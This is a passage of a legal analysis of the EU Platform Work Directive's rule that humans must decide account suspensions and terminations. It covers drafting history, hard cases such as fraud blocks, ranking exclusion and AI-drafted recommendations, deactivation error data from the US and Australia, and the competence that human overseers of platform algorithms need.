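The European Commission's proposal of December 2021 did not reserve any decisions for humans, so software could have closed a worker's account. Platforms would have been required to have people monitor the effects of automated decisions, explain those that significantly affected workers and review them on request within a week, or two weeks for smaller companies.

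The European Parliament's employment committee proposed the ban in a 2022 report. Amendment 122 provided that automated systems must not take decisions to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract and account, "or any decision of equivalent detriment". It also covered disciplinary measures, changes to the agreed terms of employment, and decisions affecting health and safety. A separate amendment called for human oversight of all decisions affecting working conditions. A summary of the report published by the Parliament overstated existing law in describing automated decisions with significant effects and no input from human managers as already "unlawful under Union law". Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, and a new ban would add something only because of them.

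The member states' negotiating position of June 2023 contained no equivalent of Parliament's ban. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table comparing the institutions' texts on 11 September 2023, shows the ban with no corresponding text from the member states and no draft agreement. By mid-December the negotiators had accepted a rule, but they had moved it from the article on transparency to the one on human oversight and changed it from a prohibition on software to a requirement that a human being decide.

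The negotiators also dropped disciplinary measures, changes to agreed terms, and decisions affecting health and safety from Parliament's list. Article 10(5) therefore lets software issue a formal warning or lower a courier's rating, unless the consequences are as harmful as a restriction. The words "equivalent detriment" still allow a worker to argue that the most harmful of the removed decisions are covered, but the deletions make it harder to argue that every disciplinary measure needs a human decision.

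Platforms can draw one more argument from the negotiating papers. In a note of 17 December 2023, the Council of the European Union (2023) told member states' ambassadors that the article concerned decisions on the termination of a work relationship "and those of equivalent detriment", and called terminations "the most severe decisions". If legislators were thinking mainly of terminations, a court might hesitate to apply the rule to a two-hour block. But the note's description was a short summary, qualified by the words "as it stands now", and the final article names restriction and suspension separately.

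The wording of Article 10(5) was settled by March 2024, when the Council sent Parliament the compromise text (Council of the European Union, 2024). Parliament voted for the agreed text on 24 April and approved the legal linguists' corrections on 17 September, according to a later Council note (Council of the European Union, 2024).

The March text required written reasons for suspensions and terminations "supported or, where applicable, taken" by an automated system, which implied that software would take such decisions only in exceptional cases, if at all. The phrase in the adopted Article 11 is "taken or supported". A platform might use this change to argue that the Directive still accepts some automated suspensions. The more natural explanation is that a driver whom software has suspended unlawfully should also receive reasons.

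### Blocks that software imposes at once

Suppose a ride-hailing company's software records a driver accepting six trips without completing any at 11 p.m., and locks the account until the fraud team starts work at 7 a.m. The best reading is that the company has suspended the driver without a human decision, because the article lists suspensions among the decisions a human must take, sets no minimum length for them and makes no exception for fraud.

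The company would reply that it was only keeping things as they were until a person could decide, and that a few hours at night do not have the serious impact described in recital 48. The Amsterdam District Court accepted a similar argument from Uber in 2021, but it was applying the GDPR's threshold of significance, which Article 10(5) lacks. The company could also take a milder step, such as keeping someone on duty overnight, or delaying payment for the six suspicious trips and leaving the account open.

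The platform has a better argument when a driver's licence has expired. If the law forbids driving passengers without a valid licence, a human seems to have nothing to weigh. The platform could say that the law has ended the driver's right to work and the software merely applies the law, or that a human took the decision when managers adopted the rule.

Even so, the stronger reading is that a person must approve the block. The block limits the driver's ability to work through the account, and the Directive contains no exception for decisions that follow from another law. The block may also be a mistake, because the driver may have renewed the licence without uploading it, or the software may have misread the date. Requiring approval need not put an unlicensed driver on the road, because the platform knows the expiry date long in advance. An employee can check the file the week before and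 approve a block that starts on that date if no new licence has arrived.

It is hard to say when a failed selfie check becomes a restriction. The Directive bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. Recital 41 lets them compare a selfie with the same person's earlier photograph if data protection law allows it. Under recital 59, identity checks should be reliable because some account holders rent their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors. A platform can therefore argue that a failed selfie check is like a mistyped password, because the account remains open to its owner and the person holding the phone has not yet shown that they are the owner.

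That comparison works for a request to take another photograph in better light. It is much weaker if the app locks the courier's booking calendar after three failed attempts, because a courier with a new beard could then lose a day's work. The best reading is that software may compare the faces and ask for another try, but a person must look at the photographs before the platform locks the account. Recital 46 doesn't make this distinction, and its words "any limitation" could cover even the few minutes between attempts. A court would probably not read them that broadly, since doing so would make almost any automated login check unlawful.

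The hardest case for the rule is a passenger's report that a driver has assaulted them. Another passenger may be minutes from getting into the same car. A platform would argue that it may suspend the driver immediately and automatically, because a court should interpret Article 10(5) consistently with passengers' right to physical safety. It might add that withholding the next ride while an employee reads the report is not yet a restriction. Recital 46 makes that second argument harder to sustain, because it expressly mentions access to assignments.

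Article 10(5) requires a human decision, not a full investigation. An employee on night duty can read a report about a driver, suspend the driver within a minute on incomplete information, and look into the facts the next day. On the best reading, the platform must have enough people available at all hours to act on such reports, and can't save the cost of staff by letting software decide. This reading is less convincing for a company with two employees, or on a night when the system fails and reports pile up unread. Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies, so a court would have to find one elsewhere in EU law.

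### A ranking that stops offering work

On some platforms, people lose work without being visibly blocked. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork for months after invitations from clients stop coming. According to Upwork's guidance, its Job Success Score affects a freelancer's position in search results and chances of winning new projects. Wang also cites a 2019 finding by Alex Wood and colleagues that rating and ranking systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers and in some cases threatened their livelihoods while their accounts stayed open.

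Wang points out that the Directive's protection covers restrictions on access to assignments as well as permanent account closure. If a platform's software stops showing a cleaner to customers once her rating drops below 4.2, she has lost access to assignments just as she would if the company had locked her account. The Directive is best read as requiring a person to make the decision to hide her from customers.

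The case against rests first on the Directive's definition of automated decision-making systems, which lists decisions on access to assignments separately from decisions to restrict an account. Only the second kind appears in Article 10(5). The September 2023 table supports this argument. Parliament wanted the article on written reasons to mention decisions "to restrict access to work assignments" as well as decisions to restrict the account, which suggests that it saw them as different things. The final article leaves those words out. The case against is also practical, because every ranking puts somebody last and no company could have an employee approve the order of results in every search.

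Recital 46 best answers the argument from structure, because it counts limits on access to assignments as restrictions. The practical objection does justify distinguishing between ranking workers and excluding them. Software can rank cleaners for each customer, but a person should decide whether to remove a cleaner from the results altogether. Foodinho's excellence score falls between the two, because a low enough score could have the same effect as a block in a city where every slot filled up.

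The rule is hardest to apply when a worker loses work gradually. Recital 49 lets workers ask for an explanation of "a decision, the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", but recital 48 has no such wording for the human-only rule. A platform would argue that many small sorting decisions, each harmless, never add up to a decision to restrict. The worker's best reply is that the platform chose the formula and knew how it would affect people with low scores, so the combined result is of equivalent detriment.

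The worker would also have to prove that the platform caused the loss of work. Wang argues that an empty calendar may reflect weak demand, a change in the worker's profile, customers' preferences or the platform's own intervention, and that a worker who sees only the result cannot tell which. Useful records would show the date of each change in ranking or eligibility, the type of job and the work available at the time. Reviewers could then compare similar periods and ask the platform to explain any loss of work that demand and customers' choices did not account for. Without such records, a court may never consider whether a human should have made the decision.

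### Two hundred names and an AI agent

If a manager selects all the names on a list of 200 drivers whom the software has marked for deactivation and clicks "approve", then on a literal reading of the rule a human being has taken 200 decisions. The manager could have removed any name, and the Directive sets no minimum time for each case.

The better reading is that the manager took none of the decisions. Article 10(5) refers to a decision about the account "of a person", and someone who has not looked at a driver's case has no basis for choosing between closing the account and keeping it open. Uber's two-employee check did not satisfy the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, so a single click by one employee would be even less adequate. But the number of names is not decisive. If the company is leaving Lisbon, a manager can properly close 200 accounts there at once, because the reason is the same for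 everyone and no driver's conduct is in question. Each driver may have a different explanation, however, when the list concerns suspected fraud.

An AI agent makes token human involvement harder to detect. The agent might collect the trip data, read the complaints, recommend termination and draft a letter with reasons, which an employee then reads and sends. The Directive allows software to help, since Article 11 requires reasons for decisions that an automated system "supported". The decision is the employee's own if the employee can open the underlying evidence, has time to do so and sometimes disagrees with the agent, even when the agent wrote the whole letter.

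A worker could argue against this from SCHUFA, where the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself because the lender drew strongly on it. If employees accept the agent's recommendation in nearly every case, the agent has in effect decided. The platform would answer that SCHUFA interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR and dealt with a gap in protection that arose because one company produced the score and another used it, while under Article 10(5) it matters only who took the final step. That answer is weaker if the agent also selects the evidence. A recommendation that leaves out the driver's three earlier complaints about a faulty app gives even a conscientious employee little reason to disagree. And if the agent closes the account automatically unless somebody objects within an hour, no human has taken the decision, because the lack of an objection may only mean that nobody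 looked at the case.

### Proof, remedies and business users

A driver usually cannot see whether a person or a program closed the account. The Directive puts the burden of proof on the platform in disputes over employment status. If a driver shows facts suggesting that a dismissal was retaliation for exercising rights under the Directive, the platform normally has to prove another reason. The Directive has no similar provision for the human-only rule. Article 21 does require member states to let courts order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. This could include login records showing how long an employee had the file open. National courts will have to decide what follows if the platform has kept no such records. The Amsterdam appeal court held the lack of evidence against Uber, but it was applying the GDPR.

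The Directive also does not say whether a termination by software is void, though it requires access to redress and adequate compensation. Suppose a program closes a driver's account on 1 March, and an employee examines the case properly on 8 March and reaches the same conclusion. One court might award the driver a week's lost income, and another might treat the account as open until the platform starts again and takes a lawful decision. Data protection authorities can also fine the platform, even if the driver would have lost the account anyway.

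Only Article 11, on human review, excludes "business users", the self-employed traders covered by the 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. The exclusion begins "This Article shall not apply", so as the directive is worded, a human being must still take the decision to suspend a business user's account. The drafting history fits this reading, since the September 2023 table shows that the member states put their exclusion in the article on review. Recitals 49 and 54 likewise give the 2019 regulation priority only for "human review".

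Article 26 of the Directive preserves rights under other EU laws alongside the Directive's own. This suggests that the 2019 regulation, which according to Wang requires ranking disclosures and complaint procedures, does not deal fully with the treatment of business users, though a platform might argue that it does. The exclusion does make the human-only rule harder to use. A freelance translator who counts as a business user has the right to a human decision, but cannot rely on Article 11 for the written reasons that might reveal whether a person made the decision.

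## Arguments for and against reserving termination for humans

The human-only rule makes platforms pay people to make decisions that software could make in a moment. Trade unions and human rights groups think this is worth the cost, mainly because closing an account ends a person's income at once. Uber and Lyft say people already review their decisions, and they object less to human review than to procedures they think put passengers at risk. The strength of the case for the rule depends partly on how often platforms close accounts by mistake, which nobody has measured well.

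### How often platforms close the wrong accounts

Campaigners often cite the Texas survey in Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), but the survey was small. Of the 127 workers who answered online between December 2022 and March 2023, 40 ("nearly a third") reported a deactivation, and fewer than 20 of those 40 ("nearly half") were later cleared. A drivers' association hired local platform workers to find respondents, and each verified respondent received a $15 gift card. Human Rights Watch says that the sample is not representative and that nobody could check answers such as those about pay.

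The survey's figures also do not separate closures by software from closures by staff, although Simet and Bacciarelli describe these cases as deactivations by an algorithm and Human Rights Watch calls the process largely automated. This limit matters more for the human-only rule, because without that separation the figures can't show whether human decision-makers would have made fewer mistakes.

Better data come from Seattle, which gave drivers a right to challenge deactivations in 2021 and where a centre run by the Drivers Union helped them to do it. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington report, analysed about 1,400 verified cases from July 2021 to January 2023. About 80% of the drivers whom the union helped got their accounts back (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). This figure doesn't measure how often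 companies were wrong, because over half the cases concerned minor matters such as an expired licence, and a driver who renews a licence gets the account back even if the company was right to close it. Lyft objected that the study ignored other ways of asking for a review.

Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers*, however, reports that in a New York survey of 341 deactivated drivers, 95% of the 154 who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which campaigns against unfair deactivation, collected the answers, and a survey of deactivated drivers probably misses many who have returned to work. The Independent Drivers Guild, a rival group that Uber has partly funded, says it won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of its cases, but Uber could not confirm the number. The two results may be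 compatible, because the guild's cases include late vehicle inspections and missing paperwork, which are easy to fix.

Uber told Wishnia that it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many were removed wrongly. To estimate an error rate, somebody would have to review a random sample of all deactivations, including those that drivers never contested. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* has platforms report deactivations and reinstatements to the city, which would at least give a reversal rate that did not depend on who answered a survey.

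### The cost of a mistake

Human Rights Watch and the drivers' unions both make the simplest argument for the rule. They argue that closing an account stops a worker's earnings immediately, and that later reinstatement does not undo all the damage. They conclude that a person should look at the case before the platform closes the account.

The first two steps are well supported. A delivery worker in Texas told Human Rights Watch that the delivery company Favor had accused her of failing to complete an order. She sent photographs and location data, and Favor reopened her account within a week, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent. The campaign group ACRE surveyed 727 deactivated American drivers and found that close to two-thirds had fallen behind on bills, according to Futurism. A mistake by one company can also prevent a worker from working for others. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered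 to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* describes a London driver whom Uber accused of sharing his account after the app detected sign-in attempts from two places. A month later the city's transport authority revoked his licence, so he could not drive for Uber's competitors either.

Termination does less harm to the many Europeans who use platforms for a second income, although a platform can't easily tell which workers have savings or another job. It is more doubtful that high stakes justify reserving the decision for humans. High stakes are a reason to use whichever method makes fewer mistakes, which would be software if it were more accurate than people.

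### What a person can take into account

Supporters of the rule reply that a human can consider facts missing from the data. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* gives the common example of a driver who was not at fault in an accident, but whose driving record still shows it. The background check then counts the accident against the driver, a mistake that a person who read the accident report would see at once.

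Human review works only if the company lets its staff use what they learn. Umair Ayyub delivered meals for Uber Eats in Canberra, and Uber's software sent him warnings because fewer than 85% of his ratings were positive. Staff in the Philippines or India then assessed his reply, but they could consider only five prescribed matters and had to ignore what he told them about parking, traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. In April 2026 a full bench of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ordered Uber to reactivate him. According to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, the bench held that only "a human actor" could weigh considerations as Australia's deactivation code requires.

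Uber had people involved at the stage that mattered in Ayyub's case, but it removed the main advantage of using them by limiting what they could consider. The argument from context therefore supports a rule reserving termination for humans only if it also requires that the person be free to weigh the whole case. Even then, experiments on automation bias suggest that people may defer to the software's recommendation.

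### Reasons from someone answerable

A second argument for reserving termination for humans applies even if software decides accurately. A company that takes away someone's livelihood owes that person reasons, and those reasons are worth little unless somebody can answer questions about them and change the decision if they turn out to be bad. Software can't be responsible for a termination letter it produces, so a person should make the decision.

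Two Australian cases show what workers lose when nobody can answer for a platform's decision. In May 2026 the Fair Work Commission reinstated an Uber driver whom passengers had accused of dangerous driving and inappropriate behaviour. Uber's notices were too vague for him to respond to, and when he asked for details the company's chatbot sent "nonsensical" replies, according to Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*. In the Commission's decision in *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), Uber's witness had played no part in deactivating the driver, and the commissioner gave the witness's evidence little weight.

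A critic could reply that the person who answers for a decision need not have made it. Ministers answer for decisions their officials take, and a platform could appoint a manager to explain and correct whatever its software does. This reply is largely right about explanations, which the Directive requires separately, but less convincing about the original reasons for a decision. If an employee closed the account, a court can ask what the employee read and why the driver's version of events did not persuade them. A manager who first opens the file after a complaint can only reconstruct a justification. However, Article 10(5) only partly secures the benefit of having a human decision-maker to question, because it does not require the platform to identify that person.

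Making a person answerable also carries the risk that they will take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. In Elish's analysis, the human operator protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

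An employee with 200 fraud alerts to clear in a shift could easily be blamed for the results of the company's choices. The company sets the threshold, chooses the evidence on the screen and decides how long each case may take. If the employee closes an innocent driver's account, the company can say that a person made the decision and got it wrong. Companies already point to human involvement when critics object to their systems. Uber told Yoon-Hendricks that its evaluation process was "controlled by humans", and Amazon told Human Rights Watch that "there is always a human involved" in terminations at its delivery service.

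The Directive partly addresses the objection by placing the duty on the platform, which pays any fine. It also protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, but does not expressly extend that protection to whoever closes an account. Elish's argument is therefore a good reason to hold the company responsible for the system it gives its staff, but a weaker reason to let the software decide, because the driver would then have nobody to question and the company could blame a technical fault.

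### Dignity

Some people think that dismissal by a machine is degrading even when the decision is correct. They argue that a person's work deserves recognition from someone who can understand what losing it means, and that a program cannot give this recognition because it processes the worker as a set of figures. Michael Kaine, who leads Australia's Transport Workers' Union, makes a related complaint in Owner Driver about workers who cannot reach a human when an app cuts them off.

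A human decision does not necessarily supply the recognition, since an employee who spends 40 seconds on a file and sends a standard letter has hardly recognised the worker. Some workers might prefer a clear rule, applied equally to everyone, to a manager's opinion of them. Bhairavi Desai, head of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, called deactivation "a basic issue of work and dignity", but Wishnia reports that she explained this as knowing the charges and having an opportunity to answer them. A human could deny a driver both. Dignity in this sense supports a right to be heard more than it supports the human-only rule, though it is hard to see how a worker could really be heard without a person listening.

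### Slower dismissal and the cost of review

The rule could also limit platforms' power by making deactivation slower and more expensive. Software can close ten thousand accounts as cheaply as one, so a platform can credibly threaten all its workers at once. About half of the Texas respondents told Human Rights Watch that they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. If each closure takes up an employee's time, a company has some reason to close fewer accounts and to fix faulty rules that generate too many cases.

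A software fault in London shows what can happen without that delay. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber drivers say £80 goodwill payment fails to cover three days lost* that Uber's system failed to warn drivers in August 2026 that their profile photographs were about to expire, and they lost access for three days. The GMB union estimates that this happened to hundreds of drivers. An employee who had to approve each block would probably have noticed something wrong long before the hundredth block.

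However, the ordinary cost of review is probably too small to restrain a large platform. Foodinho's deactivations and blocks in Italy came to about 165 a day in 2022. If an employee spent ten minutes on each, the work would take three or four full-time employees. A company with more than 36,000 couriers can pay for that without changing how it treats them.

The same figures weaken the objection that small platforms cannot afford the rule. Foodinho took about 1.65 such decisions per courier that year. At that rate, a company with 200 couriers would face about one decision a day. Its main problem would be having somebody available late on a Saturday, when its only two managers might be asleep. It could pay an outside firm whose staff serve several small platforms, which Article 10(5) does not forbid. But outside staff who know little about the work and follow a narrow script would repeat the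 problem in Ayyub's case.

### Human bias and inconsistency

A critic of the rule may doubt that people, who can be prejudiced, tired or inconsistent, will treat workers more fairly than software does. The Seattle study gives this objection some support. Platforms deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour regained their accounts more often. The researchers took this to mean that the companies had more often removed drivers of colour over resolvable problems. Other explanations are possible, such as differences in which drivers asked the union for help. Still, the pattern arose in a city where, according to Uber, humans controlled the process.

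Trained adjudicators do not always agree either. Before the full bench ruled for Ayyub, two decisions of the same commission had found Uber's 85% threshold reasonable, according to HRD.

Software applies the same threshold to everyone, but the information it uses may be biased. The Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group that surveyed drivers in California, argues that customers' prejudices affect the ratings on which Uber and Lyft rely. If so, a consistent program would penalise the same drivers every time. A human reviewer might notice that the low ratings came without explanations, but might also share the customers' prejudice. That risk is a good reason for platforms to record and compare their reviewers' decisions. It would justify letting software decide alone only if the software's errors were fewer or easier to correct, and the available surveys do not show that.

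### Passengers' safety

Uber's strongest public objection to dismissal protections concerns dangerous drivers. In September 2026 the Fair Work Commission ordered the company to reinstate a driver after three passengers had complained of speeding and phone use. Uber's records put him at 93 km/h in a 60 km/h zone, but the commissioner did not have enough raw data to accept those figures, and the passengers had not given evidence. Uber appealed, and its head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, said that platforms "must be able to act on legitimate safety reports" (So, 2026, *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*). Uber also says that asking some complainants for more detail could retraumatise them.

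A serious concern is that some reinstated drivers may have done what passengers said they did. The Fair Work Commission has reinstated a driver with more than 15 complaints against him, and another whom Uber had removed for alleged sexual misconduct that the commission did not find established. Drivers do not always win these cases, however. *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (Australasian Lawyer, November 2026) reports one driver's defeat.

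These cases concern how much evidence a company needs and how fully it must let a driver respond. They do not show that human decision-makers are too slow. Kaine answered Uber's complaint by calling for "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". Uber says it already uses humans for these decisions, and a company that does so would lose little time under Article 10(5).

Quick deactivation can itself make the work more dangerous. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch researchers they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A Seattle driver, Anwar Abdella, told Yoon-Hendricks that two drunk passengers had attacked him and then called the police. The police dropped the case, but Uber had already deactivated him, and he did not get his account back for nearly a year. Drivers who expect such treatment have a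 reason not to report violent passengers.

### Whether a good appeal would protect workers better

Someone who accepts all the arguments about error could still prefer to let software decide first and spend the money on appeals. First decisions will sometimes be wrong whether a person or software makes them. An independent panel that hears both sides is more likely to find the truth than a hurried company employee, and compensation can make up for the lost income. On this view, Article 10(5) is wrong to require human attention at the first decision rather than on appeal.

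Seattle's ordinance offers a model. As *FareShare* (2025) describes it, a company needs just cause to deactivate a driver, and a panel that includes a neutral third party decides the appeal. Washington State has since set up a similar system statewide. Comparing Seattle's 80% with the failed appeals in New York suggests that representation and an outside decision-maker make a large difference, though the samples are too different to show how large.

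The main difficulty is how long reinstatement takes. In Seattle, the drivers who got their accounts back had waited a median of 111 days. Back pay helps if the law provides it, but money that arrives months later is too late to prevent an eviction. In one Australian case, Uber argued that the Fair Work Commission could not order lost pay. The commission answered that, if so, a platform could reactivate a worker during the proceedings and "deny meaningful redress", according to TWU's *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025).

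An appeal also protects only workers who file one. Over a third of the deactivated workers in the Texas survey could not work out how to appeal. According to Washington State L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, Washington's procedure covers only a loss of access lasting three days or more and excludes deactivations for sexual assault and harassment, among other grounds. These exclusions address the safety objection, but they deny an appeal to workers who face the most serious accusations, including any who are innocent.

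An independent appeal with back pay would probably do more than a human first decision for someone who has permanently lost an account. But it would do almost nothing for a courier whom software wrongly blocks on a Saturday evening and lets back in on Sunday. A human first decision could prevent that courier's loss and also reduce the number of cases that reach the appeal panel.

### Employees who already have a right to a hearing

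Ordinary dismissal law has long required employers to hear from workers or their representatives before dismissing anyone. The International Labour Organization's 1982 convention on termination of employment, which France and Spain have ratified, says that an employer should let workers answer allegations about their conduct or performance before dismissing them, unless this would be unreasonable. A French employer must first invite the employee to an interview. Italian law requires the employer to state a disciplinary charge and hear the defence. In Germany, if there is a works council, a dismissal is void unless the employer has consulted it first.

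For a courier with an employment contract in one of these countries, the human-only rule adds little to dismissal law. A person must already hold the interview that French law requires, and an employer who let software settle the result beforehand would already risk losing in court. The rule adds more for lesser measures, such as hiding weekend slots or blocking an account for six hours. Dismissal law may not apply to these, but Article 10(5) requires a human to decide them. The rule also covers employees with weaker protection, such as those on probation, whom the 1982 convention lets countries exclude.

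Self-employed couriers usually have no right to a hearing under dismissal law, and Article 10(5) does not give them one. A platform employee could read the file carefully, close the account without asking the courier anything, and still comply with the rule. Foodinho's fraud procedure, though flawed, gave couriers six days to reply before termination. Australia's code goes further for workers who are not employees. Before making a deactivation final, the platform must send a preliminary notice with enough detail for the worker to answer, and must consider the worker's response.

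## What competence, training and authority overseers need

A courier's answer to a fraud accusation helps only if the person who reads it understands the case and can act on it. Article 10(1) to (4) of the Platform Work Directive sets standards for overseers, the people a platform assigns to monitor and evaluate its automated systems, and recital 47 explains what legislators wanted from them. It is less clear whether the same standards apply to the employee who closes an account.

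### Watching the system from day to day

Article 10(1) requires a platform to oversee the impact of individual decisions that its systems take or support, and to evaluate that impact at intervals. It sets no timetable for the overseeing, so that duty presumably lasts as long as the systems run. *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for European trade unions (Wray, 2026), reports that a European Commission expert group thought oversight under the Directive meant having a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and intervenes where necessary. A human "in the loop" would control every decision.

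An overseer doesn't have to approve each meal order that the software assigns, but the human-only rule requires a person to make each decision to close or restrict an account.

The Directive does not describe overseers' daily work, but a checklist issued in May 2026 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, gives some idea of it. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, escalation procedures and an analysis of root causes after failures. It does not bind platforms, but the tasks apply easily to platform work. If orders offered to cyclists in Milan halved overnight, an overseer who tracks that figure would open some of the cases and might find that an app update had recorded bicycles as cars. She could then correct the couriers' records, have engineers repair the update, and check whether the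 lost orders had lowered anybody's score.

### The evaluation every two years

Article 10(1) requires the evaluation to take place "regularly", and at least every two years. A platform that rewrites its pay formula every few months would struggle to justify waiting the full two years.

The evaluation must cover how individual decisions affected people, including, where applicable, their working conditions and equal treatment at work. A technical audit showing that the software runs as designed would not be enough. Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, expects platforms to check whether bias distorts earnings, access to work or the distribution of tasks. That list is the firm's own, but assessing working conditions on a delivery platform seems to require looking at pay and orders.

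Nobody can examine every decision, and Wray reports that the Commission suggests representative sampling. Order assignments vastly outnumber account closures, so a random sample of all decisions might contain no closures. Small samples also often miss rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including a wrong one. A platform would do better to sample each type of decision separately and examine a much larger share of the most harmful types. Foodinho's 6,369 deactivations in 2022 were few enough for an evaluator to read several hundred of the files.

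Testing for discrimination is harder, partly because of the Directive's privacy rules. Article 7 bans platforms from using their automated systems to infer a person's ethnic origin, disability or state of health, among other things, and under recital 39 they should not rely on workers' consent. A platform testing whether its score disadvantages disabled couriers will usually not know which couriers are disabled. It can compare groups using data it already holds lawfully, such as age. For other characteristics, the most practical method may be an anonymous survey, run with workers' representatives, in which couriers report their own scores.

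The platform must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation, but the Directive doesn't define involvement. Sending them the finished document can hardly be enough, since Article 10(4) separately requires the platform to give them information about the evaluation. A union could reasonably ask to help choose the sample and the questions, but it has no veto and no clear right to technical help. Article 13 allows representatives an expert only for consultation on new systems or substantial changes, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Wray wants governments to extend the right to an expert to the whole chapter on algorithmic management.

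A larger limitation is that "workers' representatives" covers only representatives of people with an employment relationship. On a platform that treats all its couriers as self-employed, there may be nobody entitled to take part. Wray writes that representatives of the self-employed also have no right to receive the evaluation, but Article 15 gives them access to the information under Article 10(4) where it concerns the protection of personal data. The Directive still recognises these representatives only "insofar as provided for in national law and practice". Its definition originally broke off after those words, and the European Union added the missing ending in a February 2025 correction.

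Individual couriers and the national authorities can also ask for what Article 10(4) calls "information on the evaluation". Article 8, by contrast, requires a platform to hand over its data protection impact assessment itself. Under Article 10(4), a platform might therefore send a summary and withhold the underlying figures. Representatives who took part in the evaluation would at least know what the summary had left out.

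### When a platform must change or stop a system

Article 10(3) obliges the platform to act when there is a high risk of discrimination at work, even if no victim has been identified. The platform must also act on a finding that individual decisions infringed the rights of a person performing platform work, even if only one person is affected.

In either situation the platform must take "the steps necessary" to avoid such decisions in future. It must modify the system or discontinue its use only "if appropriate", so the steps required depend on the cause of the problem. Suppose the evaluation finds that couriers lost priority in booking slots because the score counted days in hospital as missed shifts. Article 10(3) would require the platform to change the formula, because restoring those couriers' scores would not stop it from penalising the next courier who fell ill. If the cause was an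 employee misreading one medical certificate, better training might be enough. If a fraud model kept flagging drivers from one ethnic group and nobody could find out why, the platform might have to stop using it.

The Directive neither defines a high risk nor sets a deadline for the changes. It also does not require platforms to act on every harmful finding. An evaluation might show that a new pay formula had cut every courier's earnings by 10%. That affects working conditions, but Article 10(3) would not oblige the platform to reverse the cut unless it infringed somebody's rights or created a high risk of discrimination. The union would have only the figures to bargain with.

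### Enough people, with the right knowledge

Article 10(2) requires "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight and evaluation. It gives no ratio of overseers to couriers, so a regulator would have to assess whether the staff could do the work. Useful evidence would include how many alerts were waiting, how long they had waited, and who was on duty on Saturday evenings.

EDPS (2026) advises organisations to use more formal and robust oversight processes where the risk to people is high and lighter ones where it is low. Platforms can't easily justify lighter processes, because Article 8 of the Directive classes the processing of personal data by their monitoring and decision-making systems as likely to result in a high risk.

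The Directive requires overseers to have competence and training but defines neither. The tasks in Article 10 imply at least three kinds of knowledge.

Overseers need to know how the system works and how often it is wrong. Arthur Cox reads the Directive as requiring training in the system's logic and limitations. The error rate matters because a fairly accurate system can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, a platform might run a facial recognition check 10,000 times a day, with 20 of those checks involving impostors. If the system catches all 20 but also rejects 1% of genuine couriers, it will wrongly reject about 100 people, so five in six rejections will be mistakes. An overseer who knows only that the check is "99% accurate" would probably assume that most rejected couriers are impostors.

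An explanation generated by the software does not replace this knowledge. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, summarises the EDPS's view that explanations can help people understand a system but do not necessarily help them notice that it is unsuited to a particular case, and may even encourage overreliance. Some systems may also be too obscure for anyone to oversee in this way. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that when the Dutch data protection authority consulted on human intervention in 2025, some responses described certain algorithms as virtually impossible to follow. If a platform's own overseers cannot follow its fraud model, further training is unlikely to solve the problem, and the platform may need a simpler model.

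Article 10(3) implies that overseers need legal knowledge, since they can't identify a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights without knowing what these are. Recital 49 mentions labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as rights that a decision might infringe. Discrimination often arises from a rule that looks neutral, and a purely technical check can miss it. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's ranking of riders discriminated indirectly, because it penalised late cancellations without distinguishing riders who were on strike or ill from those who simply hadn't turned up.

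Overseers need to know the job itself, which is the requirement easiest to overlook. In its final guidance, published in July 2025, the Dutch authority expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. To do that, an assessor has to know which facts the software doesn't record. Somebody who has delivered meals will suspect that ten minutes without movement outside a tower block means a broken lift or a locked door. Ayyub's reviewers in the Uber Eats case had to ignore facts of this kind.

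One overseer does not need the combined knowledge of an engineer, a lawyer and a former courier. Article 10(2) refers to "persons", so a team could combine the three, provided that whoever opens a case knows enough to recognise when to ask a colleague. Training also has to keep up with the software, because training on last year's scoring formula is of little use once the platform has replaced it. Arthur Cox calls for regular training, although the word "regular" does not appear in Article 10(2). A platform could show compliance with dated training records for each major change, and with tests in which overseers judge old cases whose true outcome the company knows.

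### What authority consists of

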